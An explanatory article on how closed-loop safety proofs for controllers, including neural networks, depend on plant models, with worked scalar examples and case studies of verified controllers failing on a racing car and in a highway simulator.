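# Plant model uncertainty and the sim-to-real gap in closed-loop safety guarantees

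## What does a closed-loop safety proof assume about the physical system?

A closed-loop safety proof shows mathematically that a controller will keep a physical system, such as a car, a robot arm or an aircraft, out of states its designers consider dangerous. Control engineers call the physical system the plant. The controller takes in measurements of the plant and computes commands for it, such as a steering angle or a motor torque. Each command changes the plant, which changes the next measurements and therefore the next command, so the controller and plant form a closed loop. In much recent work the controller is a neural network, which engineers train instead of deriving. They cannot easily tell from its parameters how it will respond to an unfamiliar input, so a proof about its behaviour is useful.

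A closed-loop safety proof applies to a plant model, which is a set of equations or a simulator that stands in for a physical system such as a car. In *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lee (2015) uses the name "Kopetz principle", after the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz, for the idea that any definitive statement about a system, such as that it is stable or safe, is in fact a statement about a model of it. A proof that a differential equation is stable therefore carries over to the car only if the equation is faithful to the car, and Lee adds that this fidelity is always approximate.

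### The guarantee as a conditional

The state of a plant is the list of numbers that sums up its condition at one moment, such as position, speed and heading. For a neural network controller acting in discrete time steps, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, give a formal definition with these ingredients: a set I of initial states, a function F for how the plant moves on its own, a matrix B for how commands enter, the controller u, a set E of admissible perturbations, a step length δ, a number of steps T, and a set A(t) of unsafe states at each step t. From a state x, the model permits every next state of the form

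x + (F(x) + B·u(x) + ε)·δ, where ε is any element of E.

The perturbation ε is a disturbance, an unknown push on the plant. Because ε can take many values, the model allows a set of next states. Applying the rule repeatedly from I gives the reachable set at each step, which contains every state the loop could be in at that step. The loop avoids danger if the reachable set and A(t) share no point at any step from 0 to T. The horizon is the length of time covered, here T steps.

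The guarantee is that if the plant starts in I, moves as F and B prescribe, and meets only disturbances from E, then it enters no unsafe state within the horizon. The proof assumes all three conditions, which are claims about the physical world. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) likewise argues that, across the field of learned robot control, safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure built into the formal problem.

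*Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) notes that exact reachable sets are computable only in special cases. Verification tools therefore compute an over-approximation, a larger set guaranteed to contain the model's exact reachable set. If the larger set avoids the unsafe states, so does the exact one. If it touches them, the loop may be unsafe, or the over-approximation may be too loose. Over-approximation protects against errors in the computation but not against errors in F, B or E.

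### A plant with one number

Take a plant whose state is a single number x, say a vehicle's sideways offset from the middle of its lane:

x(k+1) = a·x(k) + u(k) + w(k), with |w(k)| ≤ 0.1.

Here w is a disturbance such as a gust of wind, and a describes how the current offset carries over to the next step. The controller u = −0.5x stands in for a network, and a state is safe if |x| ≤ 0.3. In the notation above, δ and B are 1, F(x) is (a − 1)·x, and E is the interval from −0.1 to 0.1.

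If the engineer's model has a = 1, the closed loop is x(k+1) = 0.5·x(k) + w(k). When |x| is at most 0.2, its value at the next step is at most 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2. A plant that starts at 0 therefore never exceeds 0.2, which is well inside the safety limit, so the proof succeeds. It holds over an unlimited horizon because the same check applies at every step. The interval from −0.2 to 0.2 is a robust positively invariant set, meaning that a state inside it cannot leave under any allowed disturbance. *A One-step Approach to Computing a Polytopic Robust Positively Invariant Set* (2015) uses the fact that, for linear systems with bounded disturbances, the smallest such set is also the set of states reachable from the origin. The bound of 0.2 is tight, since a constant disturbance of 0.1 brings the state arbitrarily close to it.

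Verifying a real network is rarely this easy. Suppose a tool bounds x and u separately, ignoring the fact that u always acts against x. Its bound on |x| is 0.1 after one step, 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.25 after two, and 0.475 after three, which is well over the limit, although |x| never exceeds 0.2 in the model itself. Akinwande and colleagues designed their method to preserve such correlations from step to step. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a certified drug-delivery system, explains that the same build-up of approximation error limits closed-loop reachability tools to finite horizons. For unlimited horizons, researchers use certificates, which are functions of the state whose checked properties imply safety, much as the one-line check did here.

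Now suppose the real vehicle has a = 1.2. The closed loop is x(k+1) = 0.7·x(k) + w(k), and the bound rises from 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 to 0.1/0.3 = 0.333. A constant disturbance of 0.1, which the proof explicitly allowed for, produces these offsets:

| Step | Model, a = 1 | Real plant, a = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.150 | 0.170 |
| 3 | 0.175 | 0.219 |
| 4 | 0.188 | 0.253 |
| 5 | 0.194 | 0.277 |
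| 6 | 0.197 | 0.294 |
| 7 | 0.198 | 0.306 |

The plant breaks the limit at step 7. The proof's logic is valid, and a computer checking it line by line would accept it again, but the proof assumes the wrong value of a. With the correct value, safety could still be proved over a horizon of six steps, but not seven.

### How the premise can be false

A wrong value of a is only one way for model and plant to part company.

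- Parameters may be wrong. Friction, mass and inertia are hard to measure precisely and can change over time, as Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, point out in a survey of where simulators and robots differ. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) contains a numerical example: a planner travelling at 4.0 metres per second through 16 obstacle layouts, with models learned at a friction coefficient of 1.0. With the plant's friction at 0.85 the planner alone was unsafe on 3 layouts, and at 0.70 on 7. Adding a safety filter, which corrects commands before they reach the plant, brought these down to 0 and 1, though with so few layouts the difference at 0.70 falls short of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

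- Disturbances may be larger than the assumed set. Even with a = 1, a steady push of 0.16 takes the example plant to 0.31 at step 5. Wheeled and legged robots run over debris and patches of changing grip. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, simulators usually ignore such effects or replace them with simple Gaussian noise, which loses the way real disturbances cluster in space and time.

- Sensors may err. The controller in the example acts on x itself, while a real one acts on a measurement of x. A laser ray that bounces off a shiny wall reads as open space, a fault behind crashes that Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, recorded with a small autonomous racing car.

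- The model may lack some of the dynamics altogether. Most robot simulators treat links as rigid and joints as ideal, but real links bend and vibrate, and real joints have play in them. Batteries are another common omission in the survey by Aljalbout and colleagues. Motor torque depends on voltage, and voltage sags under load, so a robot accelerating hard can get less torque than its controller commanded. No choice of a repairs this kind of fault, because the true plant has state variables that the model does not contain.

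- Timing and rounding may differ. In the example, a command acts within the same step. On the automotive brake test bench that Lützow, Urbano and colleagues used, the hydraulic unit has a dead time of 0.14 seconds, which they model as nine time steps. A model without that delay would have the brakes biting nine steps early. Then there is arithmetic: equations use infinitely precise numbers, computers do not, and the small errors of a simulator's step-by-step integration can add up over a long task.

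- The environment may change after the engineers have built the model. On the same test bench the friction between brake pad and disk varies with temperature, wear-in and surface contamination. The tests included wet disks and one left to corrode for several days.

These categories overlap. With a = 1.2 the true next state is 0.5x + (0.2x + w), so the wrong parameter can also be treated as a disturbance of 0.2x + w. At x = 0.2 this disturbance can reach 0.14, which is outside the assumed set. An engineer could therefore account for the error by enlarging the set of disturbances, but only after finding out how large the error can be.

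### Why a best-fit model bounds nothing

A safety proof needs a limit on how far the plant may deviate from its model on any particular occasion. Classical methods of fitting a model to measurements of the plant do not provide this limit. As Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026) explain in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, these methods choose the parameters that minimise an average prediction error, so the resulting model is only known to describe the plant well on average.

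For the scalar plant, suppose a is 0.8 on half of all days and 1.2 on the other half, and an engineer records the same range of offsets on both. A least-squares fit gives a = 1 because the errors from the two halves cancel. The safety proof for a = 1 succeeds, but on half of all days the true a differs from 1 in the dangerous direction. If the engineer also drops the disturbance, the result is a nominal model, which predicts a single behaviour. For a vehicle that starts at 0, it predicts that the vehicle will stay at exactly 0 forever. One can prove almost any safety property of that model, but a single gust takes the real vehicle outside its prediction.

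The brake data show the same thing on hardware. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues fitted a deterministic model separately to each of eight braking tests under different conditions. The fitted value of one parameter of the pressure dynamics ranged from 2.2 to 4.1. A single model fitted jointly to six of the tests had a mean-square pressure error more than seven times that of the worst individual fit. The conventional solution would be to fit a separate model for each operating condition, but even a coarse division of temperatures and surface states gave 96 combinations before any change of hardware. Each model would still predict a single curve, with no bound on how far the brake's actual behavior could deviate from it.

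A closed-loop safety proof requires a model that allows a range of behaviours wide enough to include the plant's actual behaviour. How to interpret the guarantee depends on where that range comes from.

### Worst case, probability and confidence

A worst-case guarantee holds for every disturbance and every parameter value in a stated set, including the most damaging sequence of disturbances the set allows. The proof for a = 1 gives such a guarantee. A worst-case guarantee doesn't take into account which disturbances are likely, so a plant that would almost never fail may not qualify for one.

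A probabilistic guarantee replaces the set of disturbances with a probability distribution and bounds the chance of failure. Suppose the faulty plant has a = 1.2 and each w is drawn independently and uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1. Breaking the limit by step 7 now requires seven nearly maximal pushes in the same direction, and the calculated chance of that is about 1 in 74 billion. The plant that failed the worst-case test therefore passes this one easily. But the figure depends heavily on the assumption of independence, which makes a crosswind that blows steadily for seven steps almost impossible, when in reality it is ordinary. The result also depends on the horizon. Over unlimited time, a long enough run of hard pushes is certain to occur, so the probability of staying safe forever is zero.

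What a quoted probability refers to is also worth checking, because it may apply to each time step rather than to a whole run. Brunke and colleagues define a probabilistic constraint as one that holds with at least a given probability at each time step. If that probability were 0.99 and the steps were independent, the chance of completing 100 steps without a violation would be only about 37 per cent.

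When engineers estimate a system's range of behaviours from recordings, an unlucky set of recordings can give a range that is too narrow. A guarantee based on such a model therefore involves two probabilities. Coverage is the probability that a new run falls within what the model allows, and confidence is the probability that the recordings lead to a model with at least the stated coverage. In a pendulum example, Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff use 500 recorded runs to identify how much uncertainty the model must include. The resulting model has coverage of at least 0.95 with confidence above 1 − 10⁻⁶, meaning that fewer than one in a million such sets of 500 recordings would lead to a model with lower coverage. Raising the coverage to 0.98 at the same confidence takes about 1,160 runs. Even with confidence this high, a coverage of 0.95 means that as many as one new run in twenty may do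 something the model excludes.

A single guarantee can combine all three. *Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Badings, Romao and colleagues, 2022) considers a drone that flies in random wind and whose mass is between 0.75 and 1.25 kilograms. Weather data can support a probability distribution for the wind, but nothing indicates which masses are more likely, so the paper takes the worst case over the interval. Since the wind's distribution is unknown, the paper works from samples of it. It guarantees, with a chosen confidence over the samples, that for every mass in the interval the drone has at least a certain probability of reaching its goal without entering an unsafe state. Treating mass and wind separately also shows where more measurement would help. Uncertainty about the mass is epistemic, which *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes as a lack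 of knowledge that further data can in principle reduce. Weighing the drone would shrink the interval to almost nothing, but it would not make the wind any less random.

A worst-case guarantee assumes that the uncertainty set is large enough, and a probabilistic guarantee assumes that the distribution is right. A confidence guarantee assumes that future operation and the recordings are drawn from the same distribution. The brake tests fall well short of that for general driving, because all eight used the same pressure command. Lützow and colleagues say that a practically useful guarantee would require considerably more tests, over a wider range of conditions and with varying commands.

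## Have controllers verified on a model failed outside it?

Yes, verified controllers have failed both on hardware and in simulators that differ from the model in the proof. The most informative case is a small racing car whose laser scanner misread shiny walls. Ivanov and colleagues tried to prove twelve neural network controllers safe on a model of this car, then drove the car with each one and counted the crashes. The proof succeeded for only some of the controllers, so the crash counts also give some idea of whether having a proof made a difference.

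### A racing car in two hallways

The car comes from a racing competition called F1/10. In the study it drives along hallways joined by 90-degree right turns, at a fixed throttle, and the network only steers. The team described its motion with a kinematic bicycle model, a standard simplification that merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into another. With the constants they measured, the equations are:

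x′ = v·cos θ; y′ = v·sin θ; v′ = 1.633·(0.2·(u − 4) − v); θ′ = (v/0.45)·tan δ

Here x and y give the position, v is the speed, θ the heading, δ the steering angle and u the throttle. At the chosen throttle of 16, the speed settles at 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 metres per second. The full bicycle model also includes a slip angle, which is the angle between the direction the car points and the direction it moves. The team set this angle to zero because most verification tools cannot handle the arctangent in its formula, and they saw no significant loss of accuracy at these low speeds.

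A second model predicts the readings of the laser scanner, or LiDAR. It calculates each reading as the distance to the wall divided by the cosine of the angle between the ray and the shortest line to that wall. Readings from rays nearly parallel to the wall are therefore very sensitive to the car's heading. If the wall is 1 metre away, turning the car by one degree changes the reading at 75 degrees by about 27 centimetres, but the reading straight at the wall by only a fraction of a millimetre. The model omits noise and reflections. On the real car, a reflection can make a nearby wall appear to be at the scanner's maximum range of 5 metres.

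The team trained the twelve networks by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to earn a higher reward. They trained six with DDPG and six with TD3, a later variant of DDPG that makes learning more stable by training two evaluating networks instead of one. In each group of six, three networks had 64 neurons in each of two hidden layers and three had 128. All twelve took as input 21 of the 1,081 LiDAR rays in a full scan.

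The proof had to show that the car would stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for 7 seconds from every starting position in a strip 20 centimetres wide in the middle of the hallway. That's long enough for the car to take the first turn and get about halfway along the next hallway. The tool, Verisig, rewrites a network as a hybrid system, which combines continuous motion with discrete switches, and joins it to the hybrid system for the car and its LiDAR. Another program, Flow*, then computes an over-approximation of the reachable set.

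To keep the over-approximation tight, the team cut the starting strip into slices 0.5 centimetres wide, and tried 0.2 and then 0.1 if the proof failed. Verifying one network took 100 slices at an average of 4,126 seconds each, or about 115 processor-hours. Around a tenth of the time went on the network and most of it on the plant model, especially the LiDAR, because a ray that might hit either of two walls creates separate cases to check. Verisig finished no proofs with 61 rays.

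In the October 2019 version of the study, Verisig verified 7 of the 12 networks. It ran out of time on four of the others and crashed on the fifth, so any of these five may still be safe on the model.

For the hardware test, each network drove ten 7-second runs in each of two hallways with the same dimensions as the model. The team had covered most of the reflective surfaces in one hallway and left the other unchanged. They counted a run as safe if the car did not hit a wall. This criterion is weaker than the property in the proof, which requires the car to stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls.

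Overall, 109 of 120 runs were safe in the covered hallway and 76 of 120 in the uncovered one. The study also appeared in 2020 at HSCC, a conference on hybrid systems, and Ivanov and colleagues report somewhat different counts there:

| Version and group | Safe runs, covered | Safe runs, uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, 7 verified networks | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| 2019, 5 unverified networks | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
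| 2020, 10 verified networks | 90 of 100 | 64 of 100 |
| 2020, 2 unverified networks | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

Three more networks count as verified in the 2020 version. One TD3 network's score in the uncovered hallway drops from 9 out of 10 to 5, which lowers the total there to 72 out of 120. The other hardware scores are the same.

### Did having a proof predict safe driving?

Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification was strongly correlated with safe performance when the reflective surfaces were covered. If this means that verified networks drove more safely than the others, the counts don't support it. In the 2019 version, 91 per cent of the verified networks' runs in the covered hallway were safe, compared with 90 per cent for the others. In the 2020 version, the unverified networks did slightly better than the verified ones.

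The counts support a weaker claim, that the model is fairly accurate when few rays reflect. The 2020 version adds a direct check, in which the car was stationary at a known position and more than 90 per cent of non-reflected rays came within 5 centimetres of the model's prediction. But verified networks still crashed in 6 of 70 runs in the covered hallway, where the proof allowed no crashes. The paper attributes these crashes to LiDAR faults that the covering had not eliminated.

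In the 2019 counts for the uncovered hallway, the verified networks were safe more often than the unverified ones, in 67 per cent of runs against 58 per cent. That gap could easily be chance, and the training algorithm explains it better than the proof does. TD3 networks were safe in 54 of 60 runs and DDPG networks in only 22 of 60. Verisig had verified five of the six TD3 networks but only two of the six DDPG ones, so most of the verified networks were trained with the safer algorithm. Among the DDPG networks alone, the verified ones were safe in 2 of 20 runs and the unverified ones in 20 of 40.

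Those two verified DDPG networks scored 0 and 2 out of 10, although both had a safety proof covering every start in the strip and both scored 9 out of 10 with the surfaces covered. The 2020 version also lists both as verified. It reports a larger gap in the uncovered hallway, 64 per cent for verified networks against 40 for unverified ones, but the unverified figure comes from only two networks, which scored 8 and 0 out of 10.

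How hard a network was to verify may be a better guide to its performance outside the model than whether the proof succeeded. The team suggests that a network that needs thinner slices is less robust to changes in its input. The results in the 2019 version fit this well. The five networks verified with 0.5-centimetre slices each scored 9 out of 10 in the uncovered hallway, while the two that needed 0.2-centimetre slices scored 0 and 2. The pattern is weaker in the 2020 version, where the network that scored 2 is listed with 0.5-centimetre slices and one that needed 0.2-centimetre slices scored 8.

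The team also tested their explanation for the crashes. They went back to the simulator and randomly removed five rays around the turn, imitating a scan that had led to a crash. They did this for four of the networks, with these results:

| Network | Safe in simulation with five rays missing | Safe on the car, uncovered hallway |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 neurons, first | 24% | 0 of 10 |
| DDPG, 128 neurons, second | 51% | 4 of 10 |
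| TD3, 64 neurons, first | 75% | 9 of 10 |
| TD3, 128 neurons, first | 83% | 9 of 10 |

The order is the same in both columns, which is good evidence that missing rays caused most of the crashes. A simple change to the sensor model would therefore have exposed the weak networks before anyone drove the car. The team could not train a network that coped with missing rays, even after randomising the starting conditions and adding measurement noise during training. A reflected ray can be wrong by several metres, far more than ordinary noise. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) later found the same weakness in simulation for six F1/10 networks, both with dropped rays and with a learned model of LiDAR noise.

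### A highway proof and its simulator

A guarantee can also fail to carry over from one piece of software to another. The organisers of the ABZ 2025 conference set the challenge of showing that a neural network can drive a car on a highway without collisions. They supplied a written specification and networks trained in a simulator called highway-env. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) addresses the single-lane case, using a theorem prover for systems that combine programs with differential equations.

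They proved a rule for choosing accelerations that prevents collisions over an unlimited horizon. The rule allows for the worst the car ahead can do, which is to brake as hard as possible. Let b be the weakest braking the controlled car can count on, B the strongest braking of the car ahead, and L the length of a car. With positions x₁ and x₂ and speeds v₁ and v₂ for the controlled car and the car ahead, the basic condition is:

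x₁ + v₁²/(2b) + L < x₂ + v₂²/(2B)

Each side of the condition adds a car's stopping distance to its position, so meeting the condition keeps the cars apart even after both have stopped. If both drive at 30 metres per second, with b = 4 and B = 5 metres per second squared, their stopping distances are 112.5 and 90 metres, and the gap between them must exceed 22.5 metres plus a car length. The full rule also accounts for how far the controlled car travels before it can next react. The guarantee applies to any network that follows the rule, so a verifier only needs to search for situations where the network breaks it.

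The first problem, found before any verification, was that the specification and the simulator defined "brake" differently. In the specification, "brake" always slows the car unless it has already stopped. In the simulator's supplied configuration, it lowers a target speed by 5 metres per second, and a simple controller then moves the actual speed towards the target. Selecting "brake" at 10 metres per second with a target of 20 lowers the target to 15, so the car still speeds up. The proof therefore did not apply to the networks that came with the challenge. Prebet and colleagues switched the simulator to direct control of acceleration and trained a new network.

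Prebet and colleagues report in their conference slides that this network had no crashes in 1,000 simulated runs with ordinary traffic. The verifier still found 14,917 counterexample regions, which are sets of traffic situations in which the network breaks the rule. When the car ahead made an emergency stop and the controlled car had only its weakest braking, the network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs. All of these runs started from situations in which the proved rule could have avoided a collision, and a filter derived from the proof reduced the crashes to zero.

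The network had encountered almost no hard braking. The simulator moves the other cars with the Intelligent Driver Model, which researchers developed to study traffic congestion. Cars in that model rarely brake sharply. The simulator also assumes full braking power, contrary to the specification, and appears to start its runs from a small subset of the allowed situations.

For a second network, the team had cars begin emergency stops at random, with a 15 per cent chance in each control round, and started 80 per cent of training runs in situations where a collision was avoidable. They also made the network much smaller, to speed up verification, and assumed that braking always had the same strength. This network had no crashes in 1,000 tests with a braking car ahead, but the verifier still found 11,059 regions of counterexamples. Simulations from representative points in those regions produced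 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 with the car ahead braking.

These results are compatible because the verifier searches every situation the specification allows, including ones that random draws almost never produce. Zero crashes in 1,000 independent tests supports a failure rate below about 0.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, but only for situations drawn in the same way. The crash counts aren't failure rates, since each simulation began at a point where the verifier had already found an error in the network's choice.

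So emergency braking was the only verified behaviour that failed, and neither network counts as a verified controller that did. The proof guarantees that emergency braking is safe from any situation that meets the condition above. But when it replaced the second network's choices, 181 of the simulations in ordinary traffic and 40 of those with a braking car ahead still ended in a crash.

The cause was the simulator's Euler integration, which advances time in short steps and treats speed as constant within each one. A braking car therefore travels slightly too far in every step. Over a complete stop from speed v with step length h, the excess is v·h/2. If the car behind starts 10 metres per second faster than the car ahead, a step of 0.1 seconds shortens the final gap by half a metre, and a step of 0.01 seconds by only 5 centimetres. When the team examined these crashes with a finer step,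 the false ones disappeared, but nearly all of those caused by the network remained.

Prebet and colleagues treated their model as correct and attributed the errors to the simulator, citing the written specification. They acknowledge that this assumption doesn't always hold. It clearly held for the false crashes, because the finer step is closer to the true solution of the equations. But neither the proof nor the simulator can establish whether cars ahead brake hard or how strongly the controlled car can brake, because these depend on real traffic and real cars.

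### Other trials, including successes

*Funnel Libraries for Real-Time Robust Feedback Motion Planning* (2016) reports an earlier hardware trial with a better outcome, in which a small aeroplane with a 44-centimetre wingspan flew through rooms full of poles. For each manoeuvre in a library, the team computed a funnel, an over-approximation of the states the aeroplane could pass through under bounded disturbances. During flight, a planner chose funnels that missed the obstacles. The controllers were not neural networks. About a third of the gaps between obstacles were narrower than the wingspan. The aeroplane got through 14 of 15 courses, with one counted attempt at each, and then flew one of the courses five more times without a collision.

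On the remaining course, the aeroplane clipped a pole. The planner had picked one of the most aggressive manoeuvres in the library, and the controller commanded more than the control surfaces could deliver. The team had assumed this would never happen when computing the funnels, because including the control surfaces' limits would have taken longer. A few launches also went wrong, for example when the aeroplane touched the operator's hand, so the aeroplane was outside the starting states of most or all of the funnels. In those cases the planner cut the throttle and let it glide down, and the team repeated the launch. The score of 14 out of 15 therefore applies to flights that began roughly as the proofs required.

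For neural networks, *Verified Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Control for Stochastic Systems with Temporal Logic Tasks* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that a wheeled TurtleBot robot completed its task in all 11 runs, although it sometimes left the computed reachable sets. The robot hit an obstacle after the researchers put oil on a wheel. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) reports only successes, in the first 40 runs on the Robotarium, a shared robot testbed, and the first 10 on a four-legged robot.

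In a comparison between two simulators, results from the simpler one only partly predicted results from the more detailed one. Cleaveland and colleagues used a simplified model of an underwater vehicle to train four networks to guide it along a pipeline. The vehicle was required to stay within a set range of distances from the pipeline, except for brief departures. They tested each network in 5,000 runs on the simplified model and 300 in a detailed physics simulator. On the simplified model, all four met the requirement in at least 90 per cent of runs, with 95 per cent confidence. In the physics simulator, they could establish this for only three. The fourth had also had the smallest margin on the simplified model. But a second network, which had a comfortable margin on the simplified model even in the worst tenth of its runs, failed on that stricter measure in the physics simulator.

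### What the published record cannot show

These cases show that verified controllers can fail outside their models, and none of the explanations involves a mistake in the proof. They don't show how often this happens, because there is no count of the verified controllers that people have run on hardware. Research on the proofs is plentiful; *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, reports that a substantial part of recent work on verifying learned controllers focuses on reachability analysis. Hardware trials seem to be much rarer, and the racing car trial may be the only one that compares verified and unverified networks side by side.

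The numbers of runs are small. A network that is safe in 9 of 10 runs could have a true success rate from about 55 per cent to nearly 100. At 95 per cent confidence, ten successes out of ten rule out failure rates above about 26 per cent, and forty out of forty rule out rates above about 7 per cent. These figures assume independent runs, but the racing-car runs shared one car, one scanner and the same two hallways. All 240 of them add up to 28 minutes of driving, so a fault that appears once in a hundred hours would almost certainly have gone unnoticed.

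Some explanations for the failures are also better supported than others. Ivanov and colleagues reproduced their failures in simulation by removing rays, and Prebet and colleagues confirmed their explanation by shortening the time step. The explanation for the aeroplane's collision is plausible, but it rests on a single flight. After a crash, investigators can usually find an assumption that the real system violated, but that doesn't prove the violation caused the crash.

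Selection could bias the published record in either direction. A company whose verified controller crashes in a private test has little reason to publish, and a research group may fix the model and report only the later, successful runs. But a striking failure makes a better paper than an uneventful success, and some experimenters set out to cause one, as with the oil on the TurtleBot's wheel. The controllers are also unrepresentative. Verisig could handle only a few hundred neurons and about 40 LiDAR rays, so the racing-car results come from networks small enough to verify in 2019. They provide little evidence about whether a proof for a much larger network would carry over better or worse.

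## How does a proof allow for disturbances and unknown parameters?

A proof can cover many versions of a plant at once if its model replaces single numbers with sets, such as a range of possible masses or a set of possible disturbance forces. With a neural network controller, the usual approach is to compute the reachable set one time step at a time and include the uncertainty in each step.

### One step at a time

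Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, do this for linear plants with bounded noise. Suppose the state currently lies somewhere in a set X. Three operations give the set for the next step:

1. Enclose the network's output, by finding bounds on every command it could give for a state in X.
2. Push X and those commands through the equations of the plant.
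3. Add the disturbance set. Mathematicians call this a Minkowski sum, and it adds every possible disturbance to every possible state. For intervals it just adds the end points, so [−0.05, 0.05] and [−0.1, 0.1] give [−0.15, 0.15].

The result becomes the new X, and the computation repeats until the end of the horizon.

The first operation is difficult because networks are nonlinear. Many are built from ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The exact set of outputs of a ReLU network is computable, but it can consist of up to 2^v pieces for a network with v neurons, as Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues point out in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022). Tools therefore compute an over-approximation.

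How much this costs depends on the kind of set. Take the vehicle from the first section, with x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) + w(k), |w| ≤ 0.1 and a safety limit of 0.3. Two ReLU neurons can represent its controller u = −0.5x exactly:

u = −0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(−x)

Suppose x is known to lie between −r and r. A tool that uses intervals bounds x and u separately, as in the first section, and gets a bound of 1.5r + 0.1 for the next step.

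Zonotopes preserve some of the link between x and u. A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own factor between −1 and 1. Quantities that share a factor move together. To use zonotopes, a tool replaces each neuron with a straight line plus an error term. Here the line for ReLU(x) is 0.5x + r/4, with an error of at most r/4. The two neurons give u = −0.5x with an error of at most r/4, so the next bound is 0.75r + 0.1.

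Kochdumper and colleagues replace the straight line with a quadratic curve. This requires polynomial zonotopes, in which factors can be multiplied together. In the example, the curve halves the error in u, and the next bound is 0.625r + 0.1. Several other tools use Taylor models, which similarly combine a polynomial with an interval that contains the remaining error.

Starting from x = 0, the bounds on |x| are:

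| Step | Exact | Intervals | Straight lines | Quadratic curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.150 | 0.250 | 0.175 | 0.163 |
| 3 | 0.175 | 0.475 | 0.231 | 0.202 |
| 4 | 0.188 | 0.813 | 0.273 | 0.226 |
| 5 | 0.194 | 1.319 | 0.305 | 0.241 |

All three methods bound the same safe loop. Intervals fail to prove it safe at step 3, and straight lines fail at step 5. The quadratic bound never exceeds 0.267, so it proves safety over any horizon.

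Splitting the set is another remedy. If the tool handles negative and positive x separately, each neuron is either fully on or fully off, so even straight lines give the exact bound. Everett and colleagues combine linear bounds with splitting, and report bounds five times tighter than an earlier method in 1/150 of the computing time. The thin slices of the starting strip in the racing car study served the same purpose.

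### Constant or varying

An additive disturbance such as w is a separate term in the equations and can change at every step. An unknown parameter multiplies the state or the command, so its effect depends on their values.

Suppose the parameter a, which multiplies the vehicle's offset x at each step, can lie anywhere in [0.9, 1.1]. The closed loop multiplies x by a − 0.5, which is at most 0.6, so the bound on |x| rises from 0.2 to 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. An engineer can instead keep a = 1 and treat the parameter error as extra disturbance. While |x| is at most 0.3, the error (a − 1)·x is at most 0.03 in magnitude, so the disturbance bound rises to 0.13 and the bound on |x| becomes 0.13/0.5 = 0.26. This bound is slightly looser because it allows for the full 0.03 even when the vehicle is near the middle of the lane.

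Both versions of the proof hold as long as a is at most 1.167. The second also works with tools that accept only additive disturbances. The method of Everett and colleagues is one of these, since it assumes the plant's matrices are known. An earlier version, *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021), lists uncertainty in those matrices as an open question.

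In this example it makes no difference whether a is constant or changes from step to step, because the worst case is a = 1.1 throughout. The distinction does matter when a controller overshoots. Suppose a = 1 and the controller is u = −1.5x, so that x(k+1) = −0.5·x(k) + b, where b is an unknown push of at most 0.1 in either direction. If b comes from misaligned steering, it is the same at every step. Starting from x = 0 with b = 0.1, the offsets are 0.1, 0.05 and 0.075, and they settle at 0.067. If b can change at every step, it can switch sign each time x does, which gives offsets of 0.1, −0.15 and 0.175, with sizes approaching 0.2. A proof that treats the misalignment as a disturbance that can change at every step therefore has to allow for offsets twice as large as any that can occur.

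To avoid this, an engineer can make b an extra state with the equation b(k+1) = b(k). The starting set then includes every b from −0.1 to 0.1, and each b stays fixed for the whole run. With zonotopes, the offset and b share a factor, so the tool computes the offsets as b, 0.5b and 0.75b. A Minkowski sum at the second step would add −0.5b and b as if they were unrelated, giving a bound of 0.15 instead of the true 0.05.

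Treating a as an extra state is harder. The equations then contain the product a·x, so after k steps the offset depends on powers of a, which an ordinary zonotope can only enclose loosely. *Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Huang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) keeps these powers as products of factors. One of its examples is a car travelling at 10 metres per second with an unknown turning rate of up to 90 degrees per second in either direction. If the rate is constant, the car's possible positions after two seconds form a single curve, with ends about 12.7 metres to either side of the start. The paper's method took 0.25 seconds to compute a region that closely followed the curved shape. An ordinary zonotope method took 0.18 seconds but returned a much larger convex region.

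If the turning rate can vary, the car can swerve left and then right, and finish in a neighbouring lane facing its original direction. With a constant rate in the range, the car keeps its original direction only if the rate is zero, and then it stays in its own lane. Allowing the rate to vary makes the set of possible positions larger and harder to compute. For this case, Huang and colleagues shortened the horizon to one second, and their method took 4 seconds, compared with 0.069 seconds for the zonotope method.

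A proof for a varying parameter also covers a constant one, but not the other way round. The mass of a drone is usually constant during a flight, while the grip of a road changes from patch to patch. Huang and colleagues tested their method on a benchmark platoon of four vehicles, where an uncertain parameter represents the loss of communication between them. They changed this parameter from varying to constant, so their result does not cover a radio link that fails partway through the run.

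### The disturbance as an opponent

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability treats control as a game. At each step, the controller tries to keep the plant safe, and an opponent picks the most harmful disturbance. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) lets the opponent set unmodelled friction as well as wind gusts.

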